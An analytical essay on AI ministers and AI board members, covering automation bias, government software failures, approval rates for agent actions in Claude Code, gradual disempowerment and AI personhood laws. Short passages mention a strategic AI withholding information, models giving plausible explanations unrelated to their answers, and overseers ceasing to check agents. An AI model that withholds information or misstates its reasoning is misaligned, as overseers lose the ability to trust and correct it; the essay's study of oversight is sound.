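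A bad recommendation can be much worse than none. If a good contract is worth 100 to a city and a bad one costs it 300, following the adviser is worthwhile only if 100*α* is greater than 300(1 − *α*), which means *α* must be above 75%. An AI has no career to advance, but its vendor's instructions or its training could still bias its recommendations away from what the board wants. It can also be wrong without detecting the error, whereas the adviser in the model either knows the answer or admits that it doesn't, so for an AI *α* has to cover mistakes as well as conflicting interests.

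A better adviser also gives board members a reason to read less, even if they are neither lazy nor dazzled by technology. In the model, the benefit of a little more reading is proportional to 1 − *αe*, because reading makes no difference if the adviser would have recommended the right option anyway. With *α* at 80%, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this factor from 0.6 to 0.28, cutting the benefit by more than half.

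They may be right to do so. If a good decision is worth 100 and a mismatched one is worth nothing, moving from the first row of the table to the last raises the board's average result from 76 to 86 when *α* is 80%. When *α* is 30%, the result falls from 66 to 63.5. The break-even point is an *α* of 40%, or lower if the members value the time they save. So an adviser can gain real authority and leave the board better off, but that depends on *α*, which the board may never have measured.

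Two other features of Aghion and Tirole's model seem relevant to boards and cabinets. A superior is more likely to approve a proposal without checking it if it is urgent. And when several people share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others, unless checking gets much harder as one person does more of it. So a board of eight might read a proposal less carefully than a single owner would.

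The model's account of effort fits software less well. Human subordinates put in less effort if they expect their boss to overrule them, so a boss may do better by staying uninformed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brought this argument into AI research and suggested that it could apply to a strategic AI, which might also withhold information. Today's board assistants probably don't reduce their effort when they expect to be overruled, so a board loses less by checking its AI's work than a boss does by checking a manager's.

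The model also treats the board's knowledge as independent of the adviser, but members may get it from the adviser. In interviews about AI in the British public sector reported in *Fault Lines* (2026), one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different from the assessment, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read it closely. A director who reads only such summaries may feel well informed even though *E* is lower than it looks.

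An advisory seat matters if it brings access to information or reduces human checking. The UAE's AI cabinet member could be influential or irrelevant, depending on whether it reads every paper before ministers do or receives the agenda on the morning of the meeting.

### What did earlier research find?

In 1983, long before today's chatbots, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, which explained overreliance as a problem of attention, since people with several tasks look away from the one that seems to be running fine on its own.

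Expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

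In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. This is a good test for an AI minister whose government promises that a person will sign everything.

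### Do people check current AI models?

People who ask an AI for help with a puzzle usually accept its answer, even when it's wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, early 2026) reports three experiments in which people worked on reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the tempting answer about half the time. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right answers 93% of the time.

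The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. They consulted it on only about half of the problems, and many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the problems, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Its bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

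AI advice also seems to make people less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model that usually answered the questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that without AI, people admitted ignorance 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With AI, the figures were 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%. For a board, this would mean leaving fewer questions open even when the AI has no useful information.

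Quick feedback seems to help more than money alone. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and immediately told them whether each answer was right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. People discussed five questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an always-helpful assistant far more than an always-unhelpful one (67% against 21% of the time). Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable.

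This is a problem for procurement, because an official who picks the wrong builder may not find out for years and will probably never know how the losing bidder would have performed. Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw mistakes, so an adviser doesn't need a long record of success before people defer to it.

#### Professionals on familiar ground

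Most of these participants were solving puzzles they had no special training for. People who know their field tend to be harder to mislead:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. But good advice corrected only 29 wrong judgements, so the experts changed sides for the worse more often than for the better.
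- Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify military targets in a survey. The cadets were less prone to bias than a comparable public sample and better at judging when to trust an algorithm. Their military training, which covers AI, may be the reason, though the survey can't prove it.
- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either people or the AI alone.
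- A randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had cardiologists supervise a language model. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, and usually spotted them.

In all four studies, people knew someone would examine their answers, or at least had few cases to consider. An official with 300 files and a deadline has neither advantage.

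Yet time pressure had less effect on deference than Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per problem, they followed wrong advice about as often as before (72% against 75%), though they solved fewer problems overall. In the tissue experiment, time pressure left the rate of bad switches at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. A deadline of seconds may not reproduce the effects of a heavy workload, which wears people down over weeks.

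People may check an AI's advice less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The more accurate system can still be the better choice. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and reviewers catch six of those errors, so four get through. If a better AI is wrong in only two cases, and reviewers have become so careless that they miss both, only two get through. The second AI has much more real authority, but the public is still better off on average. The danger is that nobody will be ready if it starts making a new kind of mistake.

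#### Does agreement mean surrender?

A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, but some of those judges would have made the same decision without it. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate can also mislead, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. An AI trained on a board's old decisions could do the same without acting strategically, and the board would then have more control over it than the low rate of overruling suggests.

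It also matters whether people accept an AI's judgement or only its wording. In the security centre described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts used an AI's draft text in 91% of 108 reports on security alerts, but accepted its verdict in only 67%. Measuring how much of the AI's writing survived would have overestimated its influence on the decisions.

Long-term use doesn't always end in rubber-stamping either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed five years of AI use in diagnosing blood clots in the lung. Radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply and then levelled off. Later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed a clot the AI hadn't reported than when they dismissed one it had. Their judgment still added something to the AI's, at least where they suspected a clot.

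The mixed results are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Organisations can control some of these factors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overruling it doesn't hurt their careers. Targets matter too, because an official whose bonus depends on closing 50 files a day has a strong reason to agree with the AI.

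### Delegation that needed no title

Three of the best-documented failures of government software began as efforts to recover money or catch fraud. None of the systems had an official seat, an appointment ceremony or a human likeness.

| System | What the software did | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia (2015–2019) | Calculated welfare debts from averaged income | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, against some 433,000 people | Refunds and cancelled debts, a royal commission, and a further A$475 million in compensation agreed in 2025 |
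| MiDAS, Michigan (2013–2015) | Decided that people had committed unemployment benefit fraud | About 40,000 automatic findings, 85% of them wrong | Refunds, and a US$20 million settlement |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands (risk model from 2013) | Chose which claims officials should examine | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims of the wider scandal | The government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has cost billions of euros |

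Robodebt, which was separate from the unlawful cancellations described earlier, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The software would treat that person as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate a debt. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, the person had to find old payslips to disprove the debt, which stood if they didn't respond.

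MiDAS relied on silence too. It sent questionnaires to people suspected of fraud, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. Involving staff did not make the process reliable. Michigan's own review found that staff had played some part in another 22,600 or so findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, or staff may have handled clearer cases.

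The Dutch case is the weakest example of delegation to software. Officials made the decisions, and much of the harm came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. But the tax authority's risk-scoring system selected people for investigation, treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and flagged files without giving officials the reasons. Without those reasons, officials had little basis for disagreeing, and *E* in the model was low.

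A corporate case from 2026 shows the handover more clearly. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before running commands on a user's computer. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team plans, so users no longer had to approve each action.

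The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in removing interruptions, and users can still choose to approve actions by hand. But people hardly used their power to refuse, which gave the AI real authority before the rules changed and then became a reason to stop asking them.

How often people say no seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge than lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are less optimistic. In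 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that long use of such systems erodes the skills people need to notice problems.

### What does this order of events do to the precursor claim?

Like the Australian cancellations, this makes the claim less important but doesn't refute it. In these cases, the visible causes of delegation were the wish to save money, the number of files, and rules that treated silence as a decision. Critics gave Robodebt its name later. But the government cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all delegation begins with a symbolic grant.

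In the model, starting from the first row of the table, each percentage point by which a title reduces the members' own reading (*E*) adds half a point to the adviser's share. A title that cut *E* from 60% to 55% would add 2.5 points, while access to all the papers would add 16. The experiment on "AI employees" found no significant average change in how many errors managers caught, so even a five-point drop in *E* may be an overestimate.

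A board seat could still matter indirectly if it gets the AI access to board papers. Members normally receive them, and a secretary might add the AI to the mailing list without anyone discussing it. Access logs would show whether this happened. If the AI's permissions widened just after its appointment and staff cited the appointment as the reason, that would support the claim that symbolic grants are a precursor to real delegation. If an assistant without a title got the same files in the same month, the seat probably added nothing.

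### Would competition hand over decisions anyway?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through many ordinary decisions to use AI, without an uprising or a dramatic handover of power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and states need taxpayers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the influence people have as workers and taxpayers weakens.

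Competition then speeds up the change. Suppose one freight company lets an AI set prices every minute, while another waits for a manager to approve each change. If the AI is good, the second company loses customers until it stops asking the manager or closes. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer people able to check it. The companies that profit can use their money to influence politics, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

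In Aghion and Tirole's terms, competition makes checking harder for every company at once. A single board can decide to read more, but if the company's rivals have stopped reading, it may have to stop too to stay competitive, even if all of them would prefer that people still checked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, like a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assumes that AI will keep improving without interruption. The objection matters a great deal for the most extreme outcome, in which people can no longer afford basic necessities, because that outcome requires AI to replace nearly all human work. It matters less for the loss of checking, because Robodebt needed only division and Claude Code's users had already stopped reading most requests with the models of 2026.

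Perhaps the main reply is that competition also discourages careless delegation. A company whose AI sets ruinous prices will lose money and bring the manager back, and insurers or customers may insist on a human check. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners also keep the control that matters, much as a shareholder can profit from a company without reading its contracts. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system obey its owner isn't enough, because the owners are under pressure to serve the market.

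The most important question is who a mistake harms. The freight company loses money when it sets bad prices, so it will probably keep whatever checking is worth the expense. Robodebt's mistakes harmed welfare recipients, who couldn't switch to another government, and the programme ran for about four years. Competition protects people best when they can go elsewhere, and they often can't when a government makes the decision.

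Most agencies have no competitors, so the argument about companies applies to them only loosely. Armies are the clearest exception. Kahn and colleagues write that an American unit using Maven, a military AI system that helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. They still make the decisions, and getting information sooner could give them more time to think, but it could also mean far more targets for each person to review. No public figures show how often commanders reject the system's proposals.

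## Does an AI title give power to the AI or to the people who run it?

An AI title mostly gives power to the people who run the system, as long as they choose its model, its instructions and the documents it reads. They can present their own preferences as the advice of a neutral machine. But leaders who use an AI this way may still end up handing it real decisions, because they can't personally direct thousands of cases.

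### A second voice for the sponsor

Suppose a prime minister tells the cabinet which of two companies should build a motorway, and an AI minister then recommends the same one. If each is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, their agreement raises the chance that they are right to about 84%. If the prime minister's staff wrote instructions that make the AI repeat their boss's view, the chance stays at 70%. Ministers who don't know about the instructions will give the AI's recommendation too much weight.

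On this view, an AI title moves power from some people to others and gives the software none of its own. Influence passes from the officials who used to score bids to whoever writes the scoring instructions.

In Albania, an AI title could give power to the people who run the system. According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI, which built Diella, directly supervise the country's AI system, and no other body, such as a parliamentary committee, is responsible for it. The article warns that AI could strengthen the control over state institutions held by Prime Minister Rama, whose party has governed since 2013.

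A human minister would also owe the job to Rama, but could refuse an order, resign or tell parliament what he had asked for. So far Rama has had little to influence, since Diella isn't known to have handled a tender.

An AI can also shape decisions without recommending anything. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security think tank, notes that Diella will sort and frame the information politicians see, making countless "micro-decisions" that they don't oversee. For example, if Diella shows a minister three of eight complaints about a builder, the minister may never hear of the other five.

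### Can a company build its own independent director?

Independent directors exist to check management. The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li has proposed giving AI systems this job, with voting rights. As Oxford Law Blogs (2026) summarises the argument, an AI has no social circle to protect and no career that depends on pleasing management. The same post raises the objection that an AI reflects its designers' biases.

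An AI system that management operates isn't independent just because it has no friends. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) conclude in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* that if the person who selects or controls a company's technology has a conflict of interest, the conflict taints the technology too.

SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, fails this test because it is provided by the managers it is supposed to check. The Kazakh prime minister's office nevertheless says the "independence" of SKAI's analysis reduces the influence of human factors.

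Consider an invented company whose chief executive wants to buy a trucking firm from a friend. The board includes an AI director, and people can steer its vote at seven points:

1. The IT department tests three models on old deals and picks the one that agreed with management most often.
2. An employee writes instructions telling the AI to value growth over cash.
3. The finance team uploads the seller's profit forecast but leaves out an engineer's report that half the trucks need replacing.
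4. The chief executive's office asks which of three prices to offer, so the AI never considers whether to buy the firm at all.
5. The first answer is unfavourable, so someone rewords the question and tries again.
6. An assistant cuts twelve pages of analysis to one slide, and the warnings don't fit.
7. An employee enters the AI's vote, and could "forget" to do so if the AI opposed the deal.

Much of this is ordinary office work, and nobody has to falsify the AI's answer. The fifth step alone could be enough. If the AI favours the purchase in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one favourable answer in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. A board that sees only that answer will think the AI supports the deal.

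An AI director's independence depends partly on what it can access. A human director could phone the engineer, and an AI could do something similar if it were allowed to search the company's files.

Who gains power from an AI director's title also depends on who controls the AI. Since 2002, American law has required the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to hire the outside auditor. A similar committee could choose the AI director's model, write its instructions and control its documents. The AI would then depend on the committee, which is still better than depending on the managers it is supposed to check. Enriques, in *Time for boards to take control of tech governance*, suggests requiring listed companies to disclose how they oversee such technology, including whether they have a technology committee.

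### Who takes the blame?

The people who steer an AI aren't always held responsible for its mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human closest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure that he or she could barely control.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct gauge for the water level and relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. The accident began with a clogged filter, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines.

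Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. If an Albanian official had ten minutes to approve each of Diella's rankings, that official could be blamed in a similar way while being much less at fault.

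Leaders can also escape blame by blaming the AI. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that institutions may deflect criticism by saying that "the algorithm made the decision". But their main example shows that it can be more useful to say that humans made it. In 2023, families sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. The company denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. Leaders who sponsor an AI minister could similarly praise its independence at the launch, then argue in court that a human official signed its decisions.

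#### Do people accept the excuse?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame a government less when an algorithm makes a mistake. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they did not hold public bodies less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. But in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for errors that an AI made or helped to make. The two studies used different kinds of mistakes, so national culture may not explain the conflicting results.

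An outside supplier may shield a government from blame better than an AI does. The Dutch participants held a public body less responsible if someone else had developed the algorithm. *A cross-cultural replication of citizens' blame of politicians* (2025), with 3,600 participants, found that politicians could also reduce blame by contracting services out to private companies, though the effect was typically weaker in East Asia. If Albania buys its procurement AI from a company, Rama may deflect more blame by pointing to the company than by pointing to Diella.

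AI advice can reduce punishment for selfish behavior, but apparently no more than human advice does. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, studied people who could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to charity. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice. On average they spent 5.4 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice and 4.3 punishing those whose adviser had encouraged selfishness. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no difference. *The algorithm let them do it* reports a similar pattern for biased decisions in areas such as courts, hiring and healthcare.

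In some cases, following an algorithm gives no protection from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* describes a judge who released a drunk driver who later killed a pedestrian. In the first study, people blamed the judge about 9% more for following an algorithm's advice than for deciding alone. A second study found no significant difference. Some evidence suggested that people blamed the judge more if they thought he or she had given up the duty to decide.

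The AI's role may also affect who gets the blame. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal decision that went wrong and rate responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Human reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could reject | 4.4 | 3.2 |
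| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The reviewer's power to intervene changed along with the AI's role, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants put more blame on whoever chose to hack banks, human or AI, than on whoever had only asked for money. This suggests a leader might escape more blame by giving an AI a broad goal than by giving it precise orders, which would be a reason to delegate more.

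But officials who work with the AI may blame themselves. In three of the studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants imagined being on a bank team that had caused harm. They accepted 7 to 10 points more responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person.

#### Where does the AI's share go?

Courts can't make an AI pay, so someone else has to bear any blame that people would have put on it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in two cases each. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

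In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Often jurors had just increased everyone's share in proportion. But in 27% of the verdicts, the user or victim ended up with more than a proportional increase would explain.

One juror first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI left out, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share from the compensation, a victim who had lost $100,000 could recover at most $75,000. If the company had taken on the AI's share, the victim could have recovered up to $90,000.

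None of these experiments gave the AI a title, so they can't show whether calling it a minister would increase its share of the blame or make its sponsor look ridiculous.

### What would make an AI easier to check than a person?

Sponsors accused of controlling the AI have a serious reply. An AI has no relatives who want contracts and can't spend a bribe, and its operators can record everything it does. An instruction to favour one company would be in those records for auditors to find, whereas a bribed official won't write down the real reason for a low score. Auditors could also swap the names on two bids and run the system again to see whether the ranking changes, which they can't do with a committee that remembers its first vote.

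An AI would make it less useful to bribe the people who score bids and more useful to bribe whoever writes the AI's instructions. There would be fewer people to monitor, but one dishonest instruction could affect hundreds of tenders. The sponsors' reply therefore works only if people outside the sponsors' control can see five kinds of records.

| Record | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Instructions, with dates and authors | Whether someone changed the criteria after seeing the bids |
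| Model versions | Whether the same system judged every bidder |
| Inputs | Whether staff left out an important document |
| Outputs, including discarded ones | Whether staff repeated a question until they liked the answer |
| Human overrides, with reasons | Whether the changes keep helping the same company |

Neither the Albanian government nor the Kazakh fund is known to publish a full set of these records. SKAI runs in what Samruk-Kazyna calls a "closed loop", which protects confidential papers but means outsiders have to rely on the fund's account. The record Rama has promised losing bidders will help much less if it leaves out the instructions and discarded outputs.

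Verfassungsblog also calls for a public registry of the Albanian state's AI systems, and for a statement of the values built into each system and how they were chosen. It suggests that AKSHI or a parliamentary committee could run and evaluate pilots, with parliamentary oversight and independent audits. If AKSHI ran the pilots, the audits would be essential because the agency would be evaluating its own work.

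Auditors may be unable to repeat a decision even with a full record. EUISS reports signs that Diella uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, although no official document confirms this. If a supplier retires a model, nobody can rerun an old tender on it, so the contract would have to guarantee access to old versions. The AI's written explanation is a poor substitute for repeating the decision, since language models can produce plausible reasons that had little to do with their answer.

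Governments may object that publishing the instructions would reveal a supplier's trade secrets or help bidders game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that these risks can be real but argue that decision-makers also use them as excuses to avoid scrutiny. They recommend giving different information to different audiences and using error rates, which reveal no secrets, to decide when to demand more disclosure.

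If Diella wrongly rejected 2% of valid bids from established suppliers and 9% of those from newcomers, the government would have to explain the gap or disclose more under a rule like the one Cofone and Strandburg propose. Auditors might see the instructions immediately and bidders only after the award.

### From cover to delegation

A title that sponsors use as cover can still lead to real delegation if officials find the cover useful. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where an algorithm without a title advises judges on bail. Ozer and colleagues cite a study by the economist Alex Albright, which found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if the algorithm had recommended leniency. Experiments by Ozer and colleagues suggest that the public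 might not excuse the judges, but judges who wrongly expect to be excused could still decide differently.

Suppose an AI minister ranks the bids in 2,000 tenders a year, and the prime minister's aides care only about the 20 largest. The aides could steer those 20 by choosing which documents the AI receives, and let officials sign the other 1,980 rankings without much checking. The aides would gain power over the largest contracts, and the AI would gain real authority over the rest. The AI's title would have helped to hide the aides' influence, but it would also have been a step towards real delegation.

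The process could also stop early if the leader hands out even small contracts as favours. The record of overrides would show how far the delegation had gone. If officials almost always accepted the AI's rankings for school chairs but kept changing them for motorways, the AI would be deciding the chair contracts but not the motorway ones.

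## Do laws and public opposition stop the next step?

Laws and public opposition have kept AI systems from becoming legal persons, and company law in places like Delaware keeps them from becoming directors. These barriers have done much less to stop people from letting software make decisions. An AI whose advice people always follow is the hardest case for the law, because a human still formally makes every decision.

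If symbolic grants provoke effective resistance, opponents should cite the grants and win limits that block some real delegation. In Europe and the United States, there is a little evidence that opponents cite the grants and almost none that the limits they win block real delegation.

### The electronic person that Europe dropped

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study six options for dealing with damage caused by robots (European Parliament, 2017). Most involved insurance or compensation funds. The last was to create, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. The resolution did not grant robots any legal status, and in it Parliament said that for now a human had to be responsible.

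The idea still caused an outcry. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against it in early 2018, and the letter had 257 signatories by June. She rejected the assumption that no human could be liable for a self-learning robot. She also argued that a status modelled on that of humans could give robots rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

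The letter criticized a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Cuddy 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). This may refer to Sophia, the robot that Saudi Arabia had made a citizen the previous October. Parliament had adopted its resolution eight months before that, so Sophia's citizenship can't have inspired the proposal, though it may have made opponents keener to fight it. In *Much Ado about Robots* (Cato Unbound, 2018), the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that Sophia's citizenship deserved no legal response and advised people to note the irony and move on.

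In 2019 a group of experts advising the Commission, the New Technologies Formation, rejected legal personality for mainly practical reasons. A driverless car that was legally responsible for its own accidents could pay victims only if somebody insured it or gave it money. If the money fell short, victims would go after whoever profits from the car, and if it was enough, they would be no better off than under ordinary insurance. The experts took no position on whether an AI could sit on a company's board.

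The European Parliament then dropped the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that this is unnecessary because the law can hold the people who create, maintain or control the systems liable. Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25.

The letter probably helped, since the experts cited it as evidence that the proposal was highly controversial. But suing a robot with no money would have achieved little anyway. Parliament did not want to slow the use of robots, either. Its 2017 resolution called for places to test them in real life, and its 2020 resolution favoured pilots and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under supervision.

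### What are American lawmakers reacting to?

At least four American states have laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted nine states with such laws or bills. The table shows the status of the main ones in late 2026.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserves legal personhood for human beings | Law since 2022 |
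| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops courts and government bodies from recognising AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled |
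| Ohio | Would deny personhood and void any appointment of an AI as a director, officer or manager | Three committee hearings in 2025, unlikely to pass |
| Missouri | Would deny personhood and bar AI from corporate roles | Not known to have passed |

Ohio's legislature will probably pass no AI rules before its session ends this month, according to Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), and its unfinished bills will then lapse. In Oklahoma, LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on the bill after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that lawmakers were holding back on AI rules in general after President Trump told states not to stifle the technology. The near-unanimous House vote on the bill also suggests that it didn't stall because lawmakers wanted AI to have rights.

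Some of these measures began as a response to rivers gaining legal rights. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, granted them to the Snohomish River. Three months later, state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to bar legal status for non-human things, including AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. He called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The Regulatory Review found the same 11 categories in a South Carolina bill and in Utah's law, from which both bills copied their definitions.

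The sponsors in Ohio and Oklahoma were more worried about legal blame and marriage. Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio sponsor, wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported that Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

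Tennessee provides the best evidence that symbolic grants provoke laws. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (January 2026), the bill's sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives, chatbots on ballots in Wyoming and abroad, and suicides linked to AI companions. But they had filed the bill in February 2025, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Wyoming candidate and the best-known robot executives predate the bill, so they might have inspired it, or the sponsors might have chosen them later as vivid examples to promote it.

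None of these sponsors is known to have cited Sophia or Diella.

#### What would these laws stop?

Denying an AI legal personhood has little effect on delegation. MiDAS, which was not a legal person, accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of fraud. Tennessee's law wouldn't stop an agency there from using similar software.

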